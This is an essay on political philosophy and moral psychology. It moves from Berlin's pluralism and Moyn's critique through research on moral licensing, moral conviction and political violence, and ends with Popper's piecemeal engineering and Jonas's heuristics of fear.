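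Williams seems to have the stronger argument here, because the landowner who is told that he has lost no liberty "properly understood" is in much the same position as Fichte's pupil. Unlike Fichte, though, Dworkin spent his career defending free speech and the rights of individuals against majorities, while believing that moral questions had right answers and that he knew many of them. He is probably the best modern example of a monist who thought the true answer was liberal.

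### Does pluralism lead to liberalism?

In 1958 Berlin recommended pluralism "with the measure of 'negative' liberty that it entails". He reasoned that if values conflict, people can't avoid choosing between them, and that this is why the freedom to choose is so important. But even if somebody has to choose, it doesn't follow that the person affected should be the one to do it. A young woman's father or the government, for example, could choose for her between a career and a large family.

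The English philosopher John Gray argued in *Isaiah Berlin* (1995) and later books that if Berlin was right about values, liberalism had no special authority, because liberty is only one value among many and a pluralist has no common scale on which to show that it should usually win. Some good ways of life, such as that of a close religious community, may not survive if everyone is free to leave or to mock them. A state that restricts choice to protect such a life gives up one real good for another, as does a liberal state that makes the opposite choice. Azure (2006) similarly objected that Berlin had confused pluralism with liberalism.

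The political theorist George Crowder argued in 1994 that pluralism gave liberals no support, but he had changed his mind by the time of *Liberalism and Value Pluralism* (2002). There he argued that anyone who takes the plurality of values seriously should want a society with room for many of them, and that liberal societies have more room than others. He also argued that people who face hard choices between values need to be able to think for themselves, and that a liberal state is the kind most likely to help them learn how. Gray could answer the first argument that a world with some illiberal societies contains more variety than a world with none. The second argument is stronger, though it assumes that each person has to work out the hard choices for himself, when many people are content to let a tradition do it.

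In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), William Galston, an American political theorist who had worked in the Clinton White House, asked instead how a government could justify coercion. If no single way of life is best for everybody, a government can't justify forcing one on its citizens by saying that it is the best, so it needs another reason. Galston therefore presumed that individuals and groups should live as they see fit, and he was readier than Crowder to leave traditional communities alone, provided that their members could leave. The argument is modest, but it sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to coerce. A government can still meet that burden, and the governor who closed the newspapers will claim that the riot justified his decision.

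Berlin stopped claiming that pluralism entails liberalism. In conversations published in the early 1990s, he told the philosopher Ramin Jahanbegloo that he believed in both but that they were not logically connected. In his later writing, he relied instead on a minimum of decency to protect people. He thought nearly all societies recognise this minimum, and that it rules out slavery, torture for profit or pleasure, and making children denounce their parents. He allowed no compromise on these. A pluralist who accepts this minimum could not rule as Stalin did, but could still impose fairly strict censorship.

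### Moyn's complaint

In the most prominent recent attack on Berlin, *Liberalism Against Itself* (2023), the Yale historian Samuel Moyn argued that Berlin, Popper, Talmon and others of their generation had damaged the liberal tradition they were trying to save. Nineteenth-century liberals, in his account, believed in progress and wanted a society in which everyone could develop their powers. The Cold War liberals were so afraid of Soviet communism that they came to distrust these hopes and the Enlightenment thinkers who had taught them, and they reduced liberalism to protecting the individual from interference. Western governments were then building the most generous welfare states in history, but these went without a proper philosophical defence. Moyn thinks this left liberals with little to say when free-market politicians began to dismantle them. He treats Berlin more gently than some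 of the others because Berlin never lost his affection for the Romantics and their ideal of self-creation.

Berlin's own texts contain a partial reply. He said in 1958 that the liberty of the physically or economically strong must be restrained, and that an Egyptian peasant needs clothes or medicine before he needs personal liberty. In Turin he said that total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs, and that a society may have to limit liberty to feed the hungry and house the homeless. He admired Roosevelt's New Deal. The chapter *Isaiah Berlin, Four Essays on Liberty* accepts the label "Cold War liberal" only in a limited sense. It argues that Berlin opposed every doctrine that would sacrifice real individuals to an impersonal entity, such as the nation or the proletariat, and that Soviet communism was the obvious case both because of the times and because he came from Russia.

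Moyn could accept all this and still fairly complain about Berlin's emphasis. Berlin approved of the welfare state only in passing but described the dangers of positive liberty at length, and his readers remembered the dangers. Someone who learned politics only from *Two Concepts of Liberty* would know much more about what governments do when they are too sure of themselves than about what happens when they are too timid. But this complaint doesn't show that either of the two arguments is wrong, and Moyn's hopeful nineteenth-century liberals would also have needed some answer to them.

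Both arguments rest on a psychological claim, which is a more awkward problem for Berlin. He thought that some beliefs make cruelty easier for people who are not otherwise cruel, and his evidence was what tyrants and philosophers had written. Psychologists have since tested in laboratories whether feeling virtuous changes how ordinary people behave.

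## Does having done good make people readier to do wrong?

Having done good probably does not make people much readier to do wrong, and it may do so only when other people are watching. Psychologists call the proposed effect moral licensing. A man who clears litter from a riverbank and then throws a coffee cup out of his car window may be an example, provided he would have kept the cup if he had not cleared the litter.

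*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets out the two main ideas about how this could work. The first is moral credits, which are like savings. Good deeds build up a balance, and bad deeds reduce it and can use it up. The man with the cup knows that littering is wrong but feels his good deeds entitle him to do it, much as a traveller might buy carbon offsets before a flight that pollutes as much as ever.

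Moral credentials are proof of good character that makes a later act look innocent. In an old study of restaurants with a dress code, staff were more likely to turn away a Black couple who broke the code if they had already turned away a white couple for breaking it. Presumably the earlier refusal assured the staff that they were enforcing a rule and not discriminating, so the second refusal no longer looked wrong and they had nothing to make up for.

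### The hiring experiments

The idea of credentials comes from three experiments at Princeton, reported in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001). In the first, one group of students judged whether five insulting statements about "most women" were right or wrong, for instance that most women are not really smart. A second group judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject, and a third group read no statements. All the students then imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to visit building sites and bargain with foremen. They rated whether the job suited a man or a woman better, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant neither.

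Men who had been able to reject the statements about most women leaned further towards hiring a man, averaging 5.1, against 4.4 for men who had read about some women and 4.6 for men who had read nothing. The women's answers hardly differed between groups. To test whether just reading sexist remarks had put the men in a sexist frame of mind, Monin and Miller asked 39 more men to rate how ambiguous the statements were, without accepting or rejecting them. Those men showed no such effect.

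In the second experiment, 132 students chose one of five applicants for a job at a consulting firm. The strongest applicant had the highest grades and a degree from a prestigious college. This applicant was a white woman or a Black man for some students and a white man for the rest. The other four were always white men. The students then judged either the cement job or a post in a small-town police force whose officers told racist jokes. Students whose strongest applicant had been a woman or a Black man leaned more towards a man for the cement job or a white officer for the police post, scoring 4.8 against 4.4 for the other students.

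The third experiment tested whether the students were worried about what the experimenter thought of them. Some chose the Black star for one experimenter, and then a second, who seemed unaware of that choice, asked them the question about the police. They still averaged 4.8, compared with 4.9 for students who dealt with one experimenter throughout and 4.2 for those without credentials. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials partly reassure people about themselves. But only thirty students took part, divided among three groups, which is very few to support that conclusion.

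Monin and Miller claimed little more than this. They thought credentials made people less worried about seeming to discriminate, but no keener to do it. They expected credentials to make ambiguous acts easier, but not blatant ones. They admitted that picking the best candidate proves almost nothing about a person, though the students had behaved as if it proved something.

The psychologist Ethan Meyers raised a more basic problem years later, in his review of a plan to repeat the second experiment (in Chambers, 2023, *Revisiting moral licensing*). He pointed out that credentials are supposed to change how people interpret a questionable act, but the original experiment measured only which candidate people preferred. The students may have seen nothing questionable in that preference.

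### How big is the effect?

Other psychologists soon reported moral licensing in charitable giving, cheating, green shopping and many other areas. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated the effect at d = 0.31.

The letter d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by how much individuals typically vary. Suppose people asked for a donation give £10 on average, and about two-thirds of them give between £5 and £15. An effect of 0.31 would mean that people who had just done a good deed gave about £1.55 less. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had done the good deed would behave worse about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. So 0.31 is a small effect, but large enough for a charity to notice.

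Detecting the effect also takes many participants. The 91 studies had about 81 each, and an experiment of that size would detect a true effect of 0.31 only a little over a quarter of the time. The many reported successes from such small experiments suggest that many failures went unpublished, and Blanken and colleagues did find larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones.

This is publication bias, and statisticians have several ways of correcting for it. One is to check whether small studies report bigger effects than large ones, and to extend the trend to an imaginary study so large that chance plays no part in it. Another is to estimate how much more likely a study is to be published if its result is statistically significant, and to adjust for the missing studies. In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, Kuper and Bott (2019) applied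 both methods. The first gave an effect of −0.05, which is essentially zero, and the second gave 0.18. They suspected that the lower figure was too low and the higher one too high. Even with an effect of 0.18, a person who had done a good deed would behave worse than a person who hadn't in only about 55 of 100 comparisons.

### Repeating the experiments

Corrections of this kind depend on assumptions about studies that nobody has seen, so it is better to run the experiments again with more people.

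An influential 2009 study by Sonya Sachdeva and two colleagues, with only 14 to 17 people in each group, found that people who wrote a story about themselves using words for good qualities then pledged less to charity. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) repeated this and a companion experiment in three studies, with 105 Dutch students, 150 Dutch students and 940 Americans online, and found no licensing in any of them. Pooling the old and new results gave an effect size of d = 0.07. Around half the participants had not followed the instructions, either writing about somebody else or denying that they had the qualities, but excluding them did not produce licensing either.

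The Princeton experiments have not replicated much better. Xiao and colleagues report that a large collaboration of laboratories repeated the experiment with the insulting statements and found an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.87 among men in the original.

Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the star applicant as a registered report, in which reviewers approve the plan before anyone collects data, so publication did not depend on the result. They analysed online answers from 932 Americans. Choosing the Black star made almost no difference to people's views about the police job (d between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on whom they counted). Choosing the female star made people *less* inclined to prefer a man for the cement job (d between −0.38 and −0.50), a pattern psychologists call moral consistency, in which one good act leads to another.

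Participants without credentials favoured a man for the cement job more strongly than the Princeton students had, at 5.06 on the same scale. There was still a bias for credentials to license, so a decline in American sexism since 2001 probably doesn't explain the experiment's failure. A reviewer suggested, more plausibly, that choosing a woman now reminds people of arguments about positive discrimination, and they respond by insisting that sex should not matter. If so, the experiment no longer gives anyone a credential, and its failure doesn't settle whether the original result was real.

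*Moral Licensing*, a slide presentation by Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, describes the broadest test so far. Twenty-two doctoral students drew licensing studies at random from the literature and repeated them with samples two and a half times as large. They counted 25 separate findings.

| | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Moral consistency | 4% | 20% |
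| Neither | 24% | 72% |

The 8 per cent amounts to two findings out of 25, one of them only marginal. Twenty-five tests of effects that do not exist would produce about one false positive on average, so this is very little support for licensing. There is slightly more support for consistency. However, all the replications took place online, which may have affected the results.

### Does somebody have to be watching?

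In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) think the move to online research has hidden a real licensing effect. They suggest that licensing depends on reputation. Once a new colleague has seen you stay late to help somebody, you can skip the next request without seeming selfish, but you have no such reputation to draw on if nobody saw you help.

The researchers gathered 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and sorted the results by whether anyone could see what the participants did. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated the effect (Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as d) at 0.51 when participants knew they were being observed and −0.01 when they were unobserved. An effect of 0.51 is moderate. If we compared a randomly chosen person who had done a good deed with one who hadn't, the first would behave worse about 64 times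 in 100.

The figure of 0.51 for observed participants comes from just 11 results and 546 people, and the plausible range runs from 0.00 to 0.79. The figure for unobserved participants rests on 70 results and more than 15,000 people. Nobody assigned the experiments to be observed or unobserved, so the two kinds may differ in other ways. Rotella and colleagues reply that the observed results agree well with one another, that the finding held up in most of their checks, and that in-person experiments showed more licensing than online ones.

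Concern for reputation would also explain the finding in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) that people who expected to turn down a Black job candidate first went out of their way to show that they were not racist. But this explanation fits the Princeton experiments badly. Monin and Miller promised the students anonymity in the first two, and in the third the effect persisted when the second experimenter knew nothing of the earlier choice. If licensing needs an audience, the results that started the field were probably flukes. A missing audience also can't easily explain why choosing a woman pushed people in the opposite direction in the registered replication.

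Licensing is most likely absent or tiny when people are alone, but it may be real when someone is watching. We would learn much more from a few large experiments that randomly assigned people to have an audience than from another meta-analysis.

### What a saviour has in mind

Even a reliable licensing effect would explain little about Robespierre or Lenin. The experiments measured differences such as half a point on a questionnaire or a few dollars given to charity. Rotella and colleagues expect only slight lapses, and do not think that people who give to charity will go on to steal cars.

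The reasoning also differs. The director of a famine charity who has worked unpaid weekends all year might charge a family dinner to the charity in December because she feels she has earned it, which would be licensing. In January she might double the number of starving children reported in an appeal because she thinks the extra money will save lives. Her weekends have nothing to do with this second decision. She would think it acceptable for someone who had never done any good to inflate the number, but not to charge the dinner.

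The revolutionaries whom Talmon and Berlin described reasoned as she did in January. They would have been more restrained if they had relied on moral credit instead of the promise of a perfect society, since a man who has given £50 to charity can hardly feel that his gift makes up for a murder.

Moral credentials fit what happened in France more closely. Robespierre's admirers called him the Incorruptible, and a man convinced of his own purity may see justice in an execution that he would call revenge if a rival had ordered it. The motive for an execution can be ambiguous even though the act is not. Followers might make the same allowance for a leader. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* cites research in which subordinates more readily tolerated an abusive supervisor who had previously behaved well. Moral credentials are a reasonable guess about the Jacobins, but the hiring experiments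 tested something very different.

A few experiments concern good deeds that people have yet to perform. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Moral licensing or how charity can help ruin the world* (2018) describes one in which people who expected to give blood or help with a fundraiser were more likely to pick a white candidate over a Black one for a job. Rotella and colleagues found an average effect of 0.53 for intended good deeds, but that figure comes from only five results and is not corrected for publication bias. The saviour's wrong is also supposed to bring about the good, whereas in these experiments the wrong was unrelated to the good deed.

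Consistency may be a greater danger than licensing for someone committed to a cause. In their review *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, Mullen and Monin (2016) concluded that people tend to keep acting as they have before when they think abstractly about how their actions express their values, and are more prone to licensing when they think concretely about what they have done. Saint-Just thought about his values constantly, so if he believed that denouncing a traitor was a good deed, consistency would have led him to denounce another.

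Berlin was worried about a different kind of belief from feeling pleased with one's past conduct. Research on moral conviction and moral disengagement (the excuses people use to switch off their consciences) bears more directly on his claim.

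## Does moral conviction make people accept coercion and violence?

A moral conviction is an attitude that a person holds as a matter of fundamental right and wrong, and feels to be objectively true and binding on everyone. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* (Novak and Skitka, 2025) uses marijuana legalisation to distinguish such convictions from preferences and conventions. One person may want marijuana to be legal because he enjoys smoking it, which is a preference. Another may follow convention and support legalisation because most neighbouring states have already legalised it. A third may have a moral conviction that it is wrong to jail people for using it. The third person might end a friendship over the law, which the first probably wouldn't do.

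Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, measures moral conviction with questionnaires. She asks people to rate, from "not at all" to "very much", how far their feelings about an issue are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions" and based on fundamental questions of right and wrong. She does not decide beforehand which issues are moral, so one person's views on abortion may count as a moral conviction and another's as a preference.

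A strong preference differs from a moral conviction. A football fan may care enormously about his club without thinking that people in Peru ought to support it. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies covering 21 political issues. The stronger people's moral conviction about an issue, the more they tended to think their view was objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and applied everywhere (0.44), where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. The link remained after the researchers allowed for how strongly people held the view in other respects.

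Skitka also treats moral conviction as distinct from certainty. Someone can be certain that his train leaves at nine without any moral feeling about it, or see the death penalty as a serious moral question and still have doubts. The believers Berlin described had both, so research on conviction tests only part of his claim.

### Judges, majorities and compromises

In 2006 the US Supreme Court ruled that states could decide for themselves whether to let doctors help patients to die. Skitka and two colleagues had already asked people how legitimate and fair they thought the Court was. The strength of people's moral conviction about assisted suicide predicted their reaction to the ruling better than their earlier opinion of the Court did. Those with strong moral objections thought the ruling unfair and not binding, however much they had respected the judges before. Another team found the same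 pattern after the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage. *Moral and religious convictions* calls this independence of moral conviction from authorities and peers the most robustly replicated effect in the research programme.

Elizabeth Mullen and Janice Nadler tested whether offending people's moral convictions affects their behaviour. They had people read about a legal decision that agreed with their moral convictions, went against them or had nothing to do with them. They then handed out a questionnaire and a pen, and asked for both back at the end. People who had read a decision that offended their convictions were more likely to steal the pen than people who had read one they agreed with. Stealing a pen is, however, far less serious than coercion or violence.

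Moral conviction also helps people resist group pressure. In an experiment that Novak and Skitka describe, students said whether they supported torturing suspected terrorists and how much their view was a matter of moral conviction. At least a day later, they joined a computer discussion in which everyone else appeared to hold the opposite view. Students with stronger moral convictions were less likely to give way. This resistance can help both opponents and supporters of torture hold to their views when everyone around them disagrees.

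Skitka and colleagues cite work in which people with moral convictions about an issue thought less of proposed compromises on it and less of politicians willing to negotiate. In bargaining games adapted to represent political disputes, such people bargained more aggressively with opponents and made fewer concessions.

The result closest to Talmon's subject comes from a 2001 experiment on vigilante justice by Skitka and David Houston. Participants read about a defendant who was guilty, innocent or possibly either. In half the accounts the state executed him after a fair trial, and in the other half a vigilante killed him before trial. When participants knew he was guilty, they considered his death equally fair either way, and when they knew he was innocent, they considered it equally unfair. The trial affected their judgment of fairness only when they were unsure of his guilt.

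Skitka and colleagues interpret this as moral conviction making people care about ends rather than means. But the experiment also changed what people knew, and someone who already knows that the defendant is guilty has less use for a trial. The results may therefore owe as much to certainty as to morality, which would fit Berlin's argument. However, the participants had a narrator who told them the truth, while the drafters of the law of 22 Prairial had no such source.

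People with strong convictions still notice unfair procedures. In another experiment, about a donation to a charity connected with abortion, participants thought it fairer to have a say in the decision than to have none. But having a say did not affect whether those with strong convictions thought the right charity had got the money.

### Evidence people would rather not have

*The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review by Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025), covers much of the work on conviction and contrary evidence. It describes seven online experiments in France, with 3,570 participants, on how people judge research into hiring discrimination at universities. The more committed people were to gender equality as a moral cause, the more convincing they found studies that reported discrimination against women, and their earlier beliefs about how common discrimination was did not fully explain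 this. More committed people were also more likely to conclude that there was discrimination against women after reading evidence that pointed the other way.

This shows that people misread evidence they were given, but not that they would have refused to look at it. Decety and colleagues treat it as an open question whether people avoid information more when it threatens a moral conviction.

Some people may also be rigid about everything. Psychologists can test how well a person's confidence tracks his accuracy by showing him two patches of dots and asking which has more and how sure he is. People whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy on this task tend to be more dogmatic about politics and less open to other people's opinions when a moral conviction is at stake. Decety and colleagues acknowledge that conviction might impair this self-knowledge, poor self-knowledge might harden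 convictions, or something else might cause both.

### Scanning people who look at riots

In the best-known brain-imaging study in this field, by Clifford Workman and colleagues, college students reported their views and moral convictions on issues such as abortion rights and Black Lives Matter. Later, inside a scanner, they looked at photographs of violent protests, some apparently for causes they supported and some for causes they opposed, and rated how appropriate the violence was.

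The relationship between students' moral conviction and their approval of violence depended on whose side the protesters were on. When protesters supported the student's own cause, activity in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex increased with both approval of the violence and strength of conviction. These regions help register how much a person values something. When they viewed violence by their own side, students with stronger convictions about the causes they supported than about the ones they opposed also showed less activity in a region involved in deliberate reasoning.

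The scans cannot establish that righteous violence feels good and stops people thinking. The ventral striatum also responds to money and food, and in other studies it responded to silent prayer by devout Danish Christians and to the moments when Mormons felt the Holy Spirit. A student whose striatum became more active may have enjoyed the violence, or may only have been glad to see people standing up for his cause. Conviction also does not simply stop people deliberating. In a second study in the same review, participants chose which of two groups of protesters they supported more, and decisions involving stronger convictions produced more activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people pursue goals.

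The research has other limits. Brain-imaging studies tend to be small because scanning is expensive. The students had no opportunity to hurt anyone in the scanner. The researchers also could not assign convictions at random, so students with strong convictions may have differed from the rest in unmeasured ways.

### Excusing harm

Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, observed that most people disapprove of hurting others, including most people who do it. He used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people get around their own standards. They may use a milder word for what they are doing, say they were following orders, blame the victim, or think of the victim as less than human. In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues asked students to punish groups of people for bad decisions with what the students believed were electric shocks. Students who had overheard an assistant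 compare a group to animals chose stronger shocks than those who had overheard praise for it.

This may be how people who think their opponents wicked or mad keep the "quiet conscience" that Berlin described.

*An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study. It surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries, mostly supporters of the governing party or, in Muslim-majority countries, Muslims. They were asked how willing they were to use violence for their side, for example to "physically attack people who ridicule or oppose" the Liberal Party of Canada. Most were not very willing. The researchers compared the factors that earlier work had linked most closely to such willingness, and three stood out: readiness to excuse violence, obsessive passion for the cause, and a sense that others discriminated against one's group.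 The first two also stood out among 80 jailed jihadists in Spain.

Some of this is almost true by definition, because the questionnaire on excuses asks whether it is all right to fight to protect one's friends, and people who excuse fighting are likely to be readier to fight. More interestingly, commitment to the cause added little once the researchers allowed for the three main factors. They measured commitment with statements such as that the party "is important for me", and obsessive passion with statements about an almost obsessive feeling for being involved in it. Caring about a cause therefore seems different from being obsessed with it.

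If people must set aside their morals to be violent, reminding them of their morals should make them less violent. Nussio (2023), in *How Moral Beliefs Influence Collective Violence*, tested this with 2,183 residents of Mexico City, where crowds quite often beat up suspected thieves. All participants heard a story in which a man robs a woman at knifepoint and a crowd then catches, insults and punishes him. Half of them, chosen at random, had first spent several minutes answering 38 questions about their own moral beliefs. This group was less willing to join such a crowd, averaging 2.15 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.42 for the others. About 21 per cent of the group felt compassion or something similar for the thief, compared with about 14 per cent of the others.

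Because people were assigned at random to get the moral questions first, this is good evidence of cause, and it counts against the idea that morality makes people violent. But Nussio also found that people who put loyalty, authority and purity ahead of fairness and avoiding harm were more favourable to these beatings and more likely to have taken part in one. He could not assign those beliefs at random, so this result is only a correlation. Bandura's view may hold for people whose main moral rule is not to hurt anyone, but not for those who think hurting a thief is part of their duty to the neighbourhood.

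### Values that are not for sale

A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other ordinary benefits. A man may haggle over the price of his bicycle, for example, but he will refuse any offer for his vote or his daughter. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people were often outraged merely to hear someone propose such a trade.

In an experiment published in 2007, Jeremy Ginges, the anthropologist Scott Atran and two colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals in which their side would give up something important, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Some of the deals also offered a large material benefit. Among people who considered what they would give up sacred, this benefit increased anger and support for violence. Both fell when the other side made a painful symbolic concession instead. Because the researchers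 varied the deals at random, the added benefit itself probably caused the extra anger.

Decety and colleagues describe a brain-scanning study of Pakistani supporters of a jihadist group fighting over Kashmir. Greater willingness to fight and die for Islamist values went with less activity in a brain region associated with weighing downsides. This fits the idea that people do not weigh pros and cons when a sacred value is at stake, though these scans have the same limits as the scans of the students.

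Questionnaires can make people look more absolutist than they are. One study reported that opponents of genetically modified food were often moral absolutists who would not consider its benefits. Later researchers found that most of these supposed absolutists had not understood the key question or could not give a valid answer to it.

Sacred values don't fit easily into Berlin's account, in which a ruler sacrifices thousands of people because he calculates that it will make millions happy. A ruler who holds the revolution itself sacred no longer weighs harms against benefits, and he won't give it up for a smaller, more certain improvement.

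### Wanting to matter

Arie Kruglanski, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, puts much less weight on doctrine. In his account, people become violent extremists when they need to feel that they matter, find a story in which violence makes them matter, and have companions who believe it. A man who loses his job and feels he is nobody may be looking for a cause before he knows its doctrine.

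Kruglanski tested part of this with Katarzyna Jasko and Gary LaFree in a 2017 study of about 1,500 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States. Those who had suffered failures at work or in their relationships were more likely to have used violence, as were those with radical friends. Many people lose jobs and partners without attacking anyone, so these experiences can be at most part of the explanation. Investigators may also look harder for such failures in the lives of violent offenders than in the lives of nonviolent ones.

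If Kruglanski is right, certainty may come after the need to be important, because someone who badly needs to be important has a motive to believe that he has seen what others missed. The account fits a recruit better than it fits Lenin, who was already important enough by 1918 but did not become gentler.

Novak and Skitka ran three studies with 984 people in the United States and India. Stronger moral conviction about an attitude was associated with seeing it as an expression of who one is, but not with seeing it as a way of belonging to a group. This makes it less likely that people hold such convictions mainly to please their companions. But the studies relied on people's own reports of their reasons, and few people would admit to holding a moral view to fit in.

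### Most believers do not attack anyone

Moral conviction also gets people to vote, march and volunteer. During a refugee crisis in Hungary, people with stronger moral convictions about it were more likely to demonstrate, work in shelters and collect donations.

Da Costa, Páez and colleagues (2023), in *Social movements and collective behavior*, report a meta-analysis of 36 studies and 24,708 people in which moral conviction had a correlation of 0.36 with a combined measure of attitudes to protest, intentions to protest and reported participation. This moderate correlation would account for about 13 per cent of the differences between people. The measure does not separate peaceful protest from violent protest, but most protests are peaceful. A study of 2,809 protests in 101 countries between 2006 and 2020 found violence in 15 per cent and looting or vandalism in 19 per cent. So most of the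 protest that conviction leads people to join is probably harmless, and some of it is admirable.

Conviction is also linked with support for violence, though. In a separate meta-analysis in the same review, young people who felt more strongly that another group threatened their values tended to be more supportive of violent political action or more willing to take part in it (a correlation of 0.28). The researchers measured this sense of threat rather than conviction itself, and they didn't measure actual violence.

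*Bridging the gap between radical beliefs and violent behavior* (Callahan and Rosenfeld, 2025) is the most direct test of whether strong belief leads to violence. Callahan and Rosenfeld used public records on 2,103 far-right, far-left and jihadist extremists in the United States, classified by the most serious thing each had done. They expected more committed extremists to be more violent.

| | Change in the odds with each step up in commitment |
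|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | up 36% |
| Involvement in a violent plot | down 5% |
| Direct violence | up 2% |

Only the figure for civil disobedience showed a clear association. The other two were too close to zero to be meaningful. Callahan and Rosenfeld concluded that radical beliefs may be a poor guide to violent intent.

According to *Risk Matrix for Violent Radicalization*, the database they drew on includes only people who had already acted on an extremist ideology, most of whom the authorities had arrested, indicted or killed for it. Commitment might help turn a sympathiser into an active extremist without predicting which active extremists will kill, just as height may be a poor predictor of who scores most among professional basketball players, even though it strongly affects who becomes one. To find out, researchers would need to follow a large number of believers, including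 the many who never act on their beliefs.

Among jihadists, unlike the other two groups, greater commitment was associated with more violence, although jihadists had the lowest rate of direct violence of the three. *More Alike Than Unlike* (2026), a comparison of violent and non-violent extremist offenders, found something similar. Violent Islamist offenders were more likely than non-violent ones to endorse violence, while violent right-wing offenders were more likely than their non-violent counterparts to have a history of violence and antisocial behaviour. These results do little to support Talmon, because many far-left extremists also believe in a perfect order, and commitment did not predict violence among them.

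People also approve of violence far more often than they commit it. In Nussio's survey, 71 per cent agreed with the crowd that punished the thief, 45 per cent said they would join one, and about 10 per cent said they had. He deliberately described a mild beating, so the figures for something worse would presumably be lower.

A government, however, may need only people's approval to use violence. A man who wants to stab his opponent has to overcome his own reluctance and fear, but a member of the Committee of Public Safety needed only a signed warrant and the support of jurors, gaolers and a public who thought it fair. The vigilante experiment is more relevant to these supporters than the records of American extremists are, because it measured what people would accept.

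### Perfect societies and sole saviours

None of the studies above measured belief in a coming perfect society, or the belief that a catastrophe will happen unless one's own group prevents it. Neither belief is among the twelve factors that Bélanger and colleagues compared. The psychological evidence is therefore mostly about the fourth and fifth steps from certainty to coercion, dismissing objectors and accepting unfair means. There is very little evidence about the earlier steps that are supposed to lead to them.

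Julian Fernando and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who had just imagined an ideal society were more critical of their own society and more willing to work to change it. But their study was about civic engagement, so it doesn't show that imagining an ideal society makes people more willing to force others into one.

The closest well-known evidence on the feeling of being uniquely responsible is about helping. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom with someone who then seemed to have a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who believed four others were listening. So people act much more readily when they think it is up to them. But going for help hurt nobody, and the experiment did not test whether the students would have used force against someone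 to get it.

Many people would think a student justified in pushing past somebody who blocked the door, but they would be less forgiving if his only reason for pushing was to bring about a perfect world sooner.

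## Does preventing a catastrophe justify more than building a utopia?

Preventing a catastrophe probably can justify more, mainly because other people can often see the danger for themselves. Karl Popper based much of his political thought on a similar contrast, between what he called utopian and piecemeal engineering. Utopian engineering means building an ideal society from a blueprint, while piecemeal engineering means making one limited improvement at a time and checking the result. In *Utopia and Violence*, an address he gave in Brussels in 1947, Popper explained why he thought utopian engineering leads to force.

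No scientific test can settle what an ideal society should look like, so people with rival blueprints disagree much as members of rival religions do. The utopian also needs decades to carry out his plan, and in that time people may change their minds about what they want. If they do, their sacrifices may have led them away from the new goal. The utopian can keep the goal fixed only by suppressing criticism and crushing his competitors.

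Popper advised reformers to fight concrete evils, such as poverty, disease and illiteracy, instead of trying to build a utopia. People suffer from these evils "here and now" and can describe them, so it is fairly easy to agree on which are the worst. A town that opens a clinic can count after a year how many people are still ill, and close the clinic if it does no good. In *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering*, Afisi (2020) interprets this method as conservative and anti-revolutionary, though Popper's examples included a minimum income for everybody and an international police force. Popper also held that nobody may sacrifice one generation for the sake of later ones.

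Popper's advice gives less support to preventing human extinction than it seems to. He had in mind evils that people already suffer, and a reformer who tackles one of them badly can try again. Human extinction has never happened, and nobody could learn from it afterwards. People know of the danger only from arguments, and someone who finds those arguments unconvincing can't be shown anyone who is already suffering from it.

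### One danger above all the others

Preventing a large enough catastrophe can also seem to justify any sacrifice, as building a perfect society did to utopians. The dead have no use for a free press, privacy or elections, so giving up any of them to keep everyone alive can seem reasonable. Berlin blamed monism for the belief that no sacrifice is too great, but someone who fears extinction can come to believe this while agreeing with him that values conflict.

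The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) had no sympathy with utopias. Suárez Muller (2023) writes in *Exploring Spiritual Eco-Humanism* that Jonas had the horrors of the Second World War in mind when he separated responsibility from utopian hopes. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas proposed a "heuristics of fear", meaning that people judging a new technology should give more weight to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of hope. He thought that we often learn what we value only by imagining its loss. A society that took his advice would accept austerity now to protect future generations.

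Jonas then had to ask what kind of government could impose the austerity, and considered a benign tyranny. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, discusses a passage where Jonas wonders whether politics might need "a new Machiavelli" who taught in secret, and whether rulers might have to deceive the public for its own good, as Plato had suggested. *Hans Jonas' Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization* treats him as an apologist for total government control. Dinneen thinks Jonas only meant to frighten his readers into changing their habits freely, before somebody forced them to. He may well have meant that, but the threat works only on readers who believe tyranny would be the remedy if persuasion failed, and Jonas gave them little reason to doubt that it would be.

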